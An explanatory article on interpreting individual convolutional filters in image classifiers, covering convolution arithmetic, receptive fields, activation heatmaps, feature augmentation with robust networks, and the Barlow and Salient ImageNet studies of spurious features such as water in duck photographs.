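# Interpreting single convolutional filters with activation heatmaps and feature augmentation

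## What a convolutional filter computes and what its heatmap shows

A convolutional neural network is a neural network used mostly to classify and analyse images. It passes an image through a stack of layers, including convolutional layers, which consist of filters. A filter is a set of learned weights that the layer applies at every position of its input. At each position the filter produces one number, which is large where the input resembles the pattern in the weights. People don't design these patterns. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network as a whole gives the right answers, so researchers have to work out what a particular filter detects after training.

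Networks learn patterns that merely accompany an object in the training photographs. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of a network that associates cows with green pasture and then fails on cows on a sandy beach. If one filter in such a network responds to grass, and the score for "cow" depends on that filter, inspecting the filter could reveal the fault before the network is tested on a beach photograph.

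Researchers often inspect a filter using two kinds of image. An activation heatmap colours a photograph according to how strongly the filter responds at each place. An amplified image is the same photograph after an optimisation procedure has altered it to make the filter respond more strongly. Researchers hope that whatever becomes more prominent in the amplified image is what the filter detects. Both images use arithmetic that is easy to do by hand in a small case.

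### Convolution, ReLU, pooling and channels

An example input is a patch of a black-and-white picture, four pixels high and six wide, in which 0 is black and 1 is white. It contains a white vertical stripe that stops one pixel short of the bottom. The filter is a 3×3 grid of weights.

```
patch              filter
0 0 1 1 0 0        -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 0 0        -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 0 0        -1  0  1
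0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The layer lays the filter over the top left 3×3 pixels, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. The left column of pixels is black and contributes nothing, the middle column has weight zero, and the right column contributes 1 + 1 + 1, so the first output is 3. The layer then moves the filter one pixel to the right and repeats the sum, which again gives 3. At the next position the white stripe lies under the negative weights and the output is −3. When the filter has covered every position it fits into, the outputs form a grid of their own:

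```
3  3  -3  -3
2  2  -2  -2
```

This filter responds to a change from dark on the left to light on the right, and more weakly near the bottom, where the stripe ends. Most layers also add a constant, called the bias, to every output, but here it is zero. The operation is technically a cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) note in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that the two become interchangeable when the weights are learned. They also stress that the layer reuses the same weights at every location. This reuse makes the numbers at different places in a heatmap comparable.

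Most convolutional networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with 0. The first row becomes 3, 3, 0, 0 and the second 2, 2, 0, 0. The grid of numbers that one filter outputs for one image is its activation map, which researchers usually take after the ReLU. A light-to-dark edge and a blank wall now both give 0, although the filter's raw output was different for each. The ReLU can discard a lot of information this way. The online textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes a unit in the image classifier Inception V1 whose output before the ReLU is most positive for wheels and most negative for something that seems to have eyes.

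Pooling shrinks the map. A 2×2 max pooling with stride 2 divides the map into 2×2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each, which leaves 3 and 0. Average pooling would leave 2.5 and 0. The stride is the distance the window moves at each step, and convolutions can also have a stride above 1. With stride 2, the edge filter would have produced only two numbers from the patch, 3 and −3, the same as if the layer had computed all eight and dropped every second column and row. Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, with the fraction rounded down, where i is the input width, k the window width, s the stride and p the number of rows of zeros added at each border. The six-pixel-wide patch with k = 3, s = 1 and p = 0 gives 4, as above.

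A colour photograph consists of three grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A 3×3 filter applied to it has one grid of weights for each channel, 27 weights in all, and the layer adds the three results into a single map. Each filter produces its own map, and these maps are the next layer's input channels. In the cat-and-dog classifier of *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), the first layer has 32 filters and turns a photograph of 180×180 pixels into 32 maps of 178×178. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, each of which has 2,304 weights spread over 256 input channels and produces a map of 7×7 cells.

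A person can look at the nine weights of the edge filter and recognise an edge. They can't do the same with 2,304 weights that apply to the outputs of other filters. Zeiler and Fergus noted in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that researchers had mostly limited their visualisations to the first layer, where they could project features back to pixels. In higher layers, researchers have to study what a filter responds to.

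### How much of the image one cell depends on

A cell in a deep activation map sums up a whole region of the photograph, its receptive field. Two quantities are enough to compute the size of that region. Let r be the width of the receptive field in pixels and j the distance in pixels between the regions of neighbouring cells. A pixel of the image has r = 1 and j = 1. Each layer with window width k and stride s then changes them as follows:

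r_new = r_old + (k − 1) × j_old

j_new = j_old × s

The reason for the first line is that the window covers k neighbouring cells of the layer below. One of them brings in r_old pixels, and each of the other k − 1 lies j_old pixels further along and adds that many. The second line holds because a window that moves s cells at a time moves s × j_old pixels. A short network with two 3×3 convolutions, a 2×2 pooling with stride 2 and another 3×3 convolution gives:

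| Layer | k | s | r (pixels) | j (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3×3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3×3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2×2 pooling | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3×3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Each cell of the final map depends on a 10×10-pixel square of the input. The next cell in the row depends on a square shifted by 2 pixels, so the two squares share eight of their ten columns. The pooling layer adds only one pixel to the square's width, but it doubles the number of pixels that each later layer adds. A ReLU works on one cell at a time, so it changes neither the size of the squares nor the shift between them.

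*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the same sizes by working backwards from one output cell to the image with the rule r_below = s × r_above + (k − s). For the network in the table, this gives 1, 3, 6, 8 and again 10. The paper also applies the method to well-known classifiers, and lists a receptive field of 483 pixels and a spacing of 32 for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network.

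A photograph for a ResNet-50 is usually 224 pixels wide, and 224/32 = 7, so the last block of the network outputs maps of 7×7 cells. Each cell's receptive field is more than twice as wide as the photograph. With the padding that Araujo and colleagues report, the receptive field of the first cell in a row runs from 239 pixels outside the left border to pixel 243, and that of the last cell runs from 47 pixels outside the same border to pixel 435. Both span the full width of the photograph, and the same is true for its height, so any pixel in the photograph can influence any of the 49 cells.

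In practice, the pixels in a receptive field influence the cell very unevenly. Those near the centre reach it by more paths than those at the rim. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that the area with an appreciable effect has a Gaussian profile and fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. Without this concentration, it would make little sense to treat a cell as describing one place in the photograph.

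### Making the heatmap

Singla and Feizi use a typical method. They apply it to a robust ResNet-50, which is trained on adversarially perturbed images so that small changes to the input alter its output less, but the steps are the same for any convolutional network.

They run the photograph through the network and take one channel from the output of the last block. In a ResNet-50, this channel is one of 2,048 maps, each containing 7×7 numbers. They rescale the 49 numbers to lie between 0 and 1. In the small example above, the map 3, 3, 0, 0 over 2, 2, 0, 0 would become 1, 1, 0, 0 over 0.67, 0.67, 0, 0. Then they enlarge the map to the size of the photograph. Going from 7×7 to 224×224 turns 49 numbers into 50,176, and most software fills the gaps by interpolating between neighbouring cells. The "jet" colour scale converts each number into a colour, from blue for the lowest through green and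 yellow to red for the highest. Finally, they add the coloured map to the photograph pixel by pixel and divide by the largest resulting value to keep the sum within the displayable range.

Interpolation and rescaling can both mislead a reader about what made the filter fire. The heatmap looks much more detailed than the data behind it, because each cell represents a block of 32×32 pixels and interpolation creates the smooth outline of a red patch. Rescaling removes the absolute strength of the response, so a filter that barely reacts to a photograph can produce as red a peak as one that reacts strongly.

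*Deep Learning with Python* plots the map of an early filter without the photograph underneath, which works well when the map has nearly as many cells as the picture has pixels. In its example, the sixth channel of the network's first layer appears to pick out diagonal edges in a photograph of a cat. Network Dissection, a method for matching filters with human-labelled concepts, enlarges each map to the size of the image but then discards the shading. According to *Learned Features*, the method gathers a filter's activations over a whole dataset, finds the level that only 0.5% of them exceed, and marks the places in each image where the enlarged map is above that level. Because the threshold is the same for every image, the results can be compared between images, which is not possible when each photograph's map is rescaled separately, and an image on which the filter never responds strongly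 is left unmarked.

ResNets add the input of each block to its output, so a channel of the last block contains the response of one filter plus whatever earlier blocks passed along in the same channel. Papers rarely mention this complication. They still treat the channel as the unit of study and call it a filter, neuron or feature more or less interchangeably.

### Activation heatmaps and attribution maps

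An activation heatmap shows a filter's output, whether or not any later layer uses it. Readers easily mistake it for an attribution map because both usually appear as red and blue overlays on a photograph. An attribution map estimates how much each part of the image contributed to a chosen output, such as the score for "cougar". Unlike an activation heatmap, it requires information about what happens between the image and that output, typically gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given pixel or cell changed slightly.

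The best-known attribution maps for convolutional networks come from class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016. CAM combines many channels to explain one class. The value of the class map at each cell is the sum of w_k × A_k over all channels, where A_k is the activation map of channel k and w_k is that channel's weight in the class score.

Suppose a layer has two filters, and each outputs one value for a left cell and one for a right cell. Filter A outputs 4 on the left and 0 on the right, and filter B outputs 0 and 2. The "cougar" score weights A by 0.1 and B by 1, so the class map is 0.4 on the left and 2 on the right. Filter A's heatmap is brightest on the left, where the class map is darkest. Both maps are correct, because filter A responds strongly on the left but has little effect on the cougar score.

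Grad-CAM, a later version, takes the weights from the gradient of the class score, so it works for networks without the final layers that CAM requires. *Deep Learning with Python* applies it to a photograph of two elephants that the network Xception labels "African elephant" with a probability of 0.90, and the map highlights the calf's ears. The map is informative about the class, but it doesn't show whether any single filter responds to ears, because it blends all the channels of the last layer.

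Papers do not always use terms that reflect this difference. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes its heatmaps as based on CAM, though each one shows a single channel and uses no class weights. The description is partly justified, because a ResNet-50 averages the 49 cells of each channel into one number after its last block, and the classifier uses only these averages. Each cell contributes a 49th of its value to the average, so the channel's activation map also correctly attributes the average to the cells. It does not attribute the average to pixels, because each cell can depend on the entire photograph. Attribution to pixels would require choosing the filter's response as the output and computing, for example, its gradient with respect to every pixel.

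### From activation maximisation to feature augmentation

A heatmap shows where in a photograph a filter responds. It does not isolate what the filter responds to, and if the red region contains several things, the map alone cannot decide between them. Activation maximisation approaches that question from the other end, by searching for an input that makes the filter respond as strongly as possible:

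x* = argmax f(x)

Here x is an image, f(x) is the filter's response to it, and x* is the image that maximizes the response. A filter outputs a grid of numbers, so f has to reduce them to one. *Learned Features* gives the two usual choices: the value of a single cell or the sum over all the cells in the channel.

No one can try every possible image, so the search uses gradient ascent. The algorithm computes how changing each pixel would affect the response, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the response, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) compares this to ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Zeiler and Fergus credit the idea to Erhan and colleagues in 2009, but point out that the search needs a carefully chosen starting image and that its result doesn't show how far the pattern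 can vary before the filter stops responding.

The edge filter's response is a weighted sum of nine pixels, so its gradient is the nine weights. The search starts from a grey patch in which every pixel is 0.5 and the response is 0. One step of size 0.1 darkens the left column to 0.4, brightens the right column to 0.6 and raises the response to 0.6. After five steps the left column is black, the right column is white, and the response is 3, the highest that any picture can produce. The patch now shows the pattern the filter detects. The middle column is still grey because its weights are 0.

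In a deep network the gradient changes after every step, and the search generally ends at a local maximum that depends on where it began. The search in *Deep Learning with Python* starts from faint random noise around mid-grey, takes 30 steps, and rescales the gradient each time to keep the steps similar in size. For one filter in an early block of Xception, it produces a texture of horizontal lines that the chapter calls "somewhat water-like or fur-like". Activation maximisation from noise produces a synthetic visualisation, and as this description suggests, it can be hard to name what it depicts.

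Feature augmentation is the same search started from a photograph and kept near it. If x₀ is the photograph, the algorithm looks for the image with the greatest response among those whose distance from x₀ is at most some limit ε:

x* = argmax f(x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The distance is usually the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. For example, a patch of a photograph might have a faint edge, with 0.4 in the left column and 0.6 in the right, to which the edge filter gives a response of 0.6. Three steps of 0.1 change the columns to 0.1 and 0.9, raise the response to 2.4 and move the patch a distance of about 0.73. The edge now stands out, and the middle column is unchanged. Researchers hope for the same effect on a larger scale: the amplified image should exaggerate what the filter responds to and leave the rest of the scene recognisable, so that a viewer can compare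 it with the original. Without the limit ε, the search could continue until little of the photograph remained.

Feature augmentation goes by several names. Singla and colleagues call their version a "feature attack", a name that Singla and Feizi kept. Engstrom and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), had used "feature manipulation" for adding a neuron's preferred pattern to test images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses the name in its title and describes the method as "image-seeded (rather than noise-seeded) feature visualization". The word "attack" makes sense because the method resembles constructing an adversarial example, where an attacker also starts from a real image and follows a gradient. The attacker, however, maximises the score of a wrong class and tries to keep the change unnoticeable, whereas feature augmentation has to produce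 a visible change.

Feature augmentation has little to do with data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or distorts training images to give a network more variety to learn from. Those distortions don't depend on what any filter detects, and they are used to train the network's weights. Feature augmentation keeps the weights fixed and changes a picture to make one filter respond more strongly. The two methods overlap in that many implementations of feature augmentation randomly jitter, rotate or rescale the picture between steps of the search to keep noise out of the result.

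## The case for reading a filter from a heatmap and an amplified image

To find out what a filter detects, researchers usually begin with its top images, the photographs in a dataset to which it responds most strongly. These images often have several things in common, so it can be unclear which one the filter detects. Singla and colleagues give the example of a filter whose top images could suggest sky, water or ground. Heatmaps show where in each image the filter fires, and here the red regions lie on the ground, which rules out sky and water.

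Heatmaps can be ambiguous too. Another filter has monkeys in its top images, and the red region covers the body in one photograph, the tail in another and the face in a third. Singla and colleagues amplified the filter's response in the same photographs, which made the limbs and tail more prominent, and concluded that the filter detects those parts. In an example from Singla and Feizi, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, but the amplified image exaggerates the wires.

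The argument works by elimination. A pattern remains a candidate only if it lies in the red region of every top image and becomes more prominent when the filter's response increases. This relies on two assumptions, either of which can fail. The first is that the red region contains whatever made the filter fire. The second is that the optimisation exaggerates the pattern the filter already responded to in the photograph instead of adding a different one.

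### Live heatmaps and DeepDream

Researchers were already combining several views of a filter in 2015. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) released software that shows every channel of a layer while the network processes webcam video. Their network was nearly identical to AlexNet, an early and widely used image classifier. Its fifth convolutional layer outputs 256 maps of 13×13 cells, which the software displays in a greyscale grid. A user can move an object around, cover part of it or swap it for another, and see which maps brighten.

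Channel 151 of that layer responded to human faces, and also to the faces of a cat and of lions, even when the size, pose, lighting and surroundings of the face changed. The network had been trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted into 1,000 classes. None of them is "face", so a list of the classes would have given no reason to look for a face detector. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect faces because they are useful partial evidence for the classes it does have. They also found channels for text, flowers and fruit.

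For a selected channel, the software also displays the nine training images with the highest activations and several synthetic visualisations. Channel 2, for example, responds most strongly to dog faces, and its top nine images contain no flowers. Yet its live map also showed activation on the flowers of a patterned blanket, and traces of flowers appear in the synthetic visualisations. Someone who looked only at the top nine images would have missed the response to flowers. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that the views together explain a filter better than any one alone. Their evidence is a few channels they chose themselves, and they add that not all channels correspond to natural parts of objects.

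Unlike their synthetic visualisations, DeepDream starts from a photograph. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented it at Google in the same year, in the blog post *Inceptionism*. The program changes the photograph's pixels so that a chosen layer responds more strongly to whatever it already responds to. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird turns into a bird. DeepDream usually amplified a whole layer, whereas feature augmentation applies the same procedure to a single filter. DeepDream became famous mostly for its strange pictures, but the post also contained an early diagnosis of the kind of error that later work would look for systematically. Pictures of dumbbells generated from a network showed them with arms attached, which suggested that the network had never learned to separate the two.

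### Why researchers turned to robust networks

With an ordinary network, gradient ascent often raises a filter's response without producing anything a person can recognise. A simplified filter shows how this can happen. A 224×224 colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a filter adds them all up with weights of +1 and −1 in an irregular pattern. Changing each number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the response by about 1,505, but the photograph looks the same.

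Adversarial training discourages a network from depending on such patterns. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Adversarial training replaces each photograph x, with its label y, by the worst nearby version of it:

min over θ of the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner search finds the most damaging change δ of size at most ε, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the changed photograph. Both Singla and colleagues and Singla and Feizi use a network trained with ε = 3. If this change is spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in the photograph, each moves by 3/√150,528, which is about 0.008, or two of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file. The simplified filter's response would still move by more than 1,100, so a network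 that relied on this filter would do badly in training.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* gives a reason to expect that people will recognise the patterns that survive, though this isn't guaranteed. People also ignore such tiny changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them is more likely to use the features that people use. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by running the same plain gradient ascent on robust and ordinary ResNet-50s. They chose a number to increase from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, and started from various photographs or from noise. With the ordinary network, the number rose, but the result often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. With the robust network, the same recognisable pattern emerged from different starting images.

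The pattern also appeared in the test photographs to which the chosen feature responded most strongly. This matters to the argument from elimination because it connects the optimisation's output with what the filter detects in unaltered pictures. To add a pattern without destroying the original scene, Engstrom and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the chosen feature was larger than every other feature in the layer. This added stripes to some photographs and red limbs to others.

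A further experiment supports their explanation. They took two unrelated photographs and altered one until its penultimate-layer activations nearly matched the other's. The altered photograph looked almost unchanged with the ordinary network, but with the robust network it came to resemble the other photograph, so matching the activations required a visible change.

Other researchers get more legible pictures from ordinary networks by blurring or jittering the image during the search, or by restricting it to realistic images. Engstrom and colleagues object that a viewer then can't easily tell what comes from the network and what comes from these additions. Plain gradient ascent on a robust network avoids this problem, but robust networks classify somewhat less accurately. The evidence that their features are recognisable is mostly pictures, which readers have to judge for themselves. The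 main experiments used a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, although Engstrom and colleagues report nearly identical results for the full dataset.

### Explaining a classifier's mistakes

Singla and colleagues used the features of a robust network to explain the errors of other networks. Their method, Barlow, can run all the photographs of one class, such as purses, through a robust ResNet-50, which gives 2,048 feature values for each photograph. Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the inspected classifier gets a photograph wrong, and uses them to build a small decision tree that predicts the errors. A branch might test whether feature 1456 is below 0.364. A person then looks at the top images, heatmaps and amplified images for feature 1456 to work out what the branch means.

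The pictures for feature 1456 suggest that it detects buckles. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of all purses, but 41.8% of those in which this feature was below the threshold, and this group contained 64% of the errors on purses. For tiger cats, the pictures suggested a close-up of the face, and the error rate rose from 49.7% to 87.5% when that feature was weak. An engineer could add purses without buckles to the training data. As the paper notes, however, the method finds correlations, so a purse without a buckle might be hard to recognise for some other reason.

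Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also rated 1,200 sets of pictures, with five workers rating nearly every set. In the 5,971 answers, workers chose the heatmaps as the most useful part 43% of the time, the amplified images 18%, both 32% and neither 7%. Amplified images therefore helped in half of the answers and heatmaps in three quarters. For more than 800 of the features, the average ratings for ease and confidence were above 3 on a five-point scale.

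Workers who find a feature easy to describe don't necessarily agree on what it is. Singla and colleagues list among their easy examples a feature for photographs that the network classified as scuba divers, which workers described as "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". For a feature associated with greenhouses, all the listed descriptions mentioned plants or flowers. Singla and colleagues measured agreement by converting the descriptions into word vectors and comparing their directions. The average similarity between short descriptions was 0 for the diver feature and 0.41 for the greenhouse feature. Agreement tended to be higher when the pictures contained few, prominent objects.

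Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft then tried the whole method. Each looked at two groups of photographs, the first from a set that the crowd had found easy. All fourteen could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could describe both. Some of the other four struggled with features that seemed to represent more than one thing, such as sky and wires. One practitioner thought that a feature the tree used for seat belts looked like a "hair detector", and the method is meant to produce this kind of discovery.

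Barlow uses a decision tree to explain a classifier's errors, so it cannot detect a flaw that causes no errors in the dataset. For example, it would find nothing if a classifier recognised every duck in the dataset because of the water around it.

### How Salient ImageNet sorts features into core and spurious

Singla and Feizi developed their method to find this kind of dependence even when the classifier's answers are right. They call a visual attribute core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it. Fingers, for example, are spurious for the class "band aid". An earlier definition called an attribute spurious if removing it would not change the label. Workers using that definition marked limbs as spurious for dogs, because a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs.

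The method uses the penultimate layer of a robust ResNet-50, which has 2,048 numbers, each the average of one channel in the last block. These numbers are called neural features, so feature 925 is the average of channel 925. A neural activation map is a channel's activation map, rescaled and enlarged but not yet coloured.

With 1,000 classes there are about two million pairs of a class and a feature, far too many for people to inspect. For each class i, the authors therefore rank the features j by importance:

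importance(i, j) = r̄ⱼ(i) × wᵢⱼ

Here r̄ⱼ(i) is the average value of feature j over the training photographs that the robust network assigns to class i, and wᵢⱼ is the feature's weight in the score for that class. A feature with an average of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the score on average, so it ranks above one with an average of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8. The five highest-ranking features of each class were kept. Unlike Barlow's ranking, this one doesn't depend on errors, so it can pick out a feature that always leads to the right answer.

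They limited the study to 232 classes, chosen because a robust or an ordinary ResNet-50 did especially well or especially badly on them. This left 1,160 class-feature pairs. For each pair, they took the photographs that the robust network had assigned to the class, selected the five with the highest value of the feature, and made a heatmap and an amplified image of each.

The feature attack, their version of feature augmentation, takes 25 steps of size 40 and limits the total change to ρ = 500. Singla and colleagues had taken 500 steps of size 1 with the same limit. If the limit refers to Euclidean distance and pixel values run from 0 to 1, two 224×224 color photographs can be at most √150,528, or about 388, apart. A limit of 500 would then never take effect, and the number and size of the steps would determine how much of the original photograph remained.

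Five crowd workers assessed each pair. On the left they saw the five photographs, the heatmaps under the title "Highlighted visual attributes" and the feature attacks under "Amplified visual attributes". On the right were the name and definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three sample photographs. The workers decided whether the red region lay mostly on the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence. The feature counted as spurious for that class if most workers chose a separate object or the background, and as core otherwise.

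This question is easier than naming what the filter detects. A worker who can't tell whether a filter responds to ripples or to reflections can still see that the red region is in the background. Workers seem to have relied little on the amplified images. They used the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times when explaining their answers, and "amplified" only 29 times. This is partly because the instructions allowed them to ignore the amplified images unless the red region covered several objects.

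The workers marked 160 of the 1,160 pairs as spurious. These belonged to 93 classes. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five features were spurious.

### Following one feature: ducks and water

The class "drake" (male ducks) illustrates the whole procedure. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognises about 95% of the drakes in the training set, so its accuracy gives little reason to suspect a problem. The ranking selected features 341, 736, 925, 1113 and 1339 of the robust network. The workers marked 736, 1113 and 1339 as core and the other two as spurious. For this class, Singla and Feizi give the bird's head as an example of a core region and water as a spurious one.

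Feature 925 is probably a water feature. It was also among the five selected for black swans, American coots, red-breasted mergansers and hippopotamuses, and the workers marked it as spurious for all four.

The researchers then extended the workers' judgments to photographs the workers had not seen. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs of each class. From those labelled "drake", the researchers took the 65 with the highest values of feature 925 and used the activation map of channel 925 as a mask for the water in each. They did the same for every other pair of class and feature. To check whether the masks marked the same thing throughout the ranking, they showed workers the five highest and five lowest of the 65 photographs for each spurious feature, with heatmaps. For 152 of the 160 features, or 95%, most workers said that the focus was the same in both groups. This indicates that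 the heatmaps are consistent across photographs, but it doesn't test whether anyone has named the pattern correctly.

The masks then make it possible to test an ordinary network. For a photograph x and a mask m with values between 0 and 1, the authors compute

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, ⊙ multiplies the two grids cell by cell, and σ sets the strength. With σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the heatmap is deep red, 0.05 where the mask has a value of 0.2, and 0 where the filter responds least. The authors preferred noise to blacking out the region because a network that has never seen black patches in training might fail simply because they are unfamiliar.

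Noise on the region of feature 925 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 41.5 percentage points, a net loss of 27 of the 65 ducks. Noise on the three core regions lowered it by 4.6 points at most. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the spurious masks let in more noise overall. The authors therefore also increased σ for the core features until the total noise was similar. The table gives its size as the average distance between a photograph and its noisy version:

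| Feature | Workers' verdict | σ | Average size of the noise | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 925 | spurious | 0.25 | 47.5 | −41.5 |
| 341 | spurious | 0.25 | 55.2 | −46.2 |
| 736 | core | 0.25 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| 736 | core | 0.45 | 47.7 | −6.2 |
| 1339 | core | 0.45 | 54.7 | −16.9 |
| 1113 | core | 0.45 | 60.4 | −16.9 |

With noise of about the same total size, the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear. The network lost 41.5 points when the noise was on the region of feature 925 and 6.2 points when it was on the region of feature 736.

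Some of the drop may still come from noise on the duck itself. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows a spurious mask that focuses on the background but also covers much of the object. The drop therefore shows that the ordinary network is sensitive to the marked region, which is probably mostly water, but not how much of the effect is due to the water alone.

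Other classes showed the same pattern as drakes. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Across the whole dataset, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. High accuracy on the original photographs did not prevent large losses. The ordinary networks classified every test photograph of ostriches and triumphal arches correctly without noise, but very strong noise on the spurious regions (σ = 2) reduced accuracy to about 40% for the arches and almost 0% for the ostriches.

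The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, contains 52,521 photographs with masks. According to the paper, the method might miss spurious signals that aren't tied to a particular place in the image, such as a person's gender or race.

### From diagnosis to training

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended the annotations to all 1,000 classes. Workers marked 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious, across 357 classes. For 15 classes, all five features were spurious. The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a feature that appears to detect mountains is core for volcanoes and valleys but spurious for skis and marmots.

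In another study from the same paper, workers checked the masks on more photographs, 15 of the 260 with the highest values for each pair. Most workers judged the heatmaps consistent for 96% of the core features but only 87% of the spurious ones. Masks of spurious features are therefore less reliable than the earlier figure of 95% suggested, although the two studies used different numbers of photographs and slightly different questions.

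Partly for this reason, the authors changed the noise test. They combined the masks of all core features in a photograph, enlarged the result so that it covered more of the object, and treated everything outside it as non-core. Core accuracy is a network's accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy with noise inside it. A network that depends on the object should have a high core accuracy and a low spurious accuracy. The difference between the two is hard to compare across networks, because a network that withstands noise everywhere has a small difference whatever it depends on. The authors therefore divide by the largest difference that the average of the two would allow:

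relative core sensitivity = (C − S) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a)), with a = (C + S)/2

A network with a core accuracy C of 0.52 and a spurious accuracy S of 0.12 has an average accuracy of 0.32. The largest possible difference between C and S with that average is 0.64, when C is 0.64 and S is 0. The actual difference is 0.40, so the relative core sensitivity is 0.40/0.64, or about 0.62.

Among the 42 networks measured, convolutional networks scored 0.41 on average. Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, scored 0.23, so they depended more on what surrounds the object.

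The masks can also guide training. In Core Risk Minimization, the network trains on photographs with noise added outside the core region, so that the object remains its most reliable source of information. Adding noise to every batch reduced accuracy on clean photographs, so the method leaves it out of a random share of batches. It also penalizes the gradient of the loss outside the core region, which makes the network less sensitive to pixels there.

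Together, the two techniques raised the core accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 52.0% to 63.9%. Accuracy on clean photographs went from 74.4% to 75.0%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. The result shows that masks from single filters can change what a network depends on, but it is weak evidence that people have read the filters correctly. Training and testing used the same kind of noise and masks from the same robust network, so a systematic error in the masks would affect both.

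In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus and colleagues also looked for spurious features in the penultimate layer, but they examined combinations of features that vary together within a class rather than single features. To confirm that a combination was harmful, they replaced the noise test with photographs that contained the suspicious pattern but not the object. If a classifier still predicted the class, the pattern alone was enough to trigger the prediction. This test needs no mask or altered image, but someone has to find suitable photographs.

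### Reading one network to explain another

The filters in these pictures from Barlow and Salient ImageNet all belong to a robust network, but most classifiers that people want to understand are ordinary ones. When Singla and colleagues inspect a different network, they treat the extracted features as attributes of the data, which that network may or may not represent internally.

Robust and ordinary networks differ in what they depend on. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found that adversarial training lowered the average relative core sensitivity of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The networks whose filters are easiest to read therefore relied somewhat less on the object itself, and a feature that ranks highly in a robust network may matter little in an ordinary one.

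Feature 925, for example, ranked among the five most important features for several animals that live in or near water. When Singla and Feizi added noise to its region, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 41.5 points of accuracy on drakes and 27.7 on hippopotamuses, but only 4.6 on black swans and 3.1 each on coots and mergansers. The pictures of the robust filter suggest water for all of these animals, and only the noise test on the ordinary network shows for which ones the region matters.

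Even a large drop doesn't show that the ordinary network has a water filter, because noise on the water would also disturb a filter for the outline of a duck against water, or many filters that each respond slightly to the texture of waves. Channel 925 needn't detect the same thing in both networks, because they learned their channels separately and the order of the channels is arbitrary. To find out what one of the ordinary network's filters detects, a researcher has to make the heatmaps and amplified images from that filter.

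## Amplifying a feature in a photograph with an ordinary network

Singla and Feizi could use plain gradient ascent for their feature attacks because their network was robust. With an ordinary network, the same search usually gives one of two useless results. If the image can change freely, hallucinated patterns like those of DeepDream spread over the whole picture. Limiting how far the pixels can move from the photograph prevents this, but then the filter's response rises without any change a viewer can see. Hamblin, Fel and colleagues describe both failures in *Feature Accentuation* and propose a version of feature augmentation that avoids them without a robust network or a generative model. Most of the method's components come from earlier work on synthetic visualisations.

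### Why the search produces noise

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that plain gradient ascent fills an image with high-frequency patterns, which alternate between light and dark every few pixels. If the ascent runs long enough, some of what the filter detects also appears, but the high-frequency patterns dominate.

They don't fully understand the cause, but they suspect pooling and strided convolutions. A 2×2 max pooling passes on only the largest of four numbers, so the other three have a gradient of 0. A convolution with a three-pixel-wide window and a stride of 2 covers every second pixel in a row twice and the others once. Both operations make the gradient uneven from pixel to pixel, and each step of the search adds this unevenness to the picture.

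Blurring the image at every step removes the noise but also real edges. Restricting the search to images that a generative model can produce gives the most realistic pictures, but the generative model's contribution is hard to separate from the network's.

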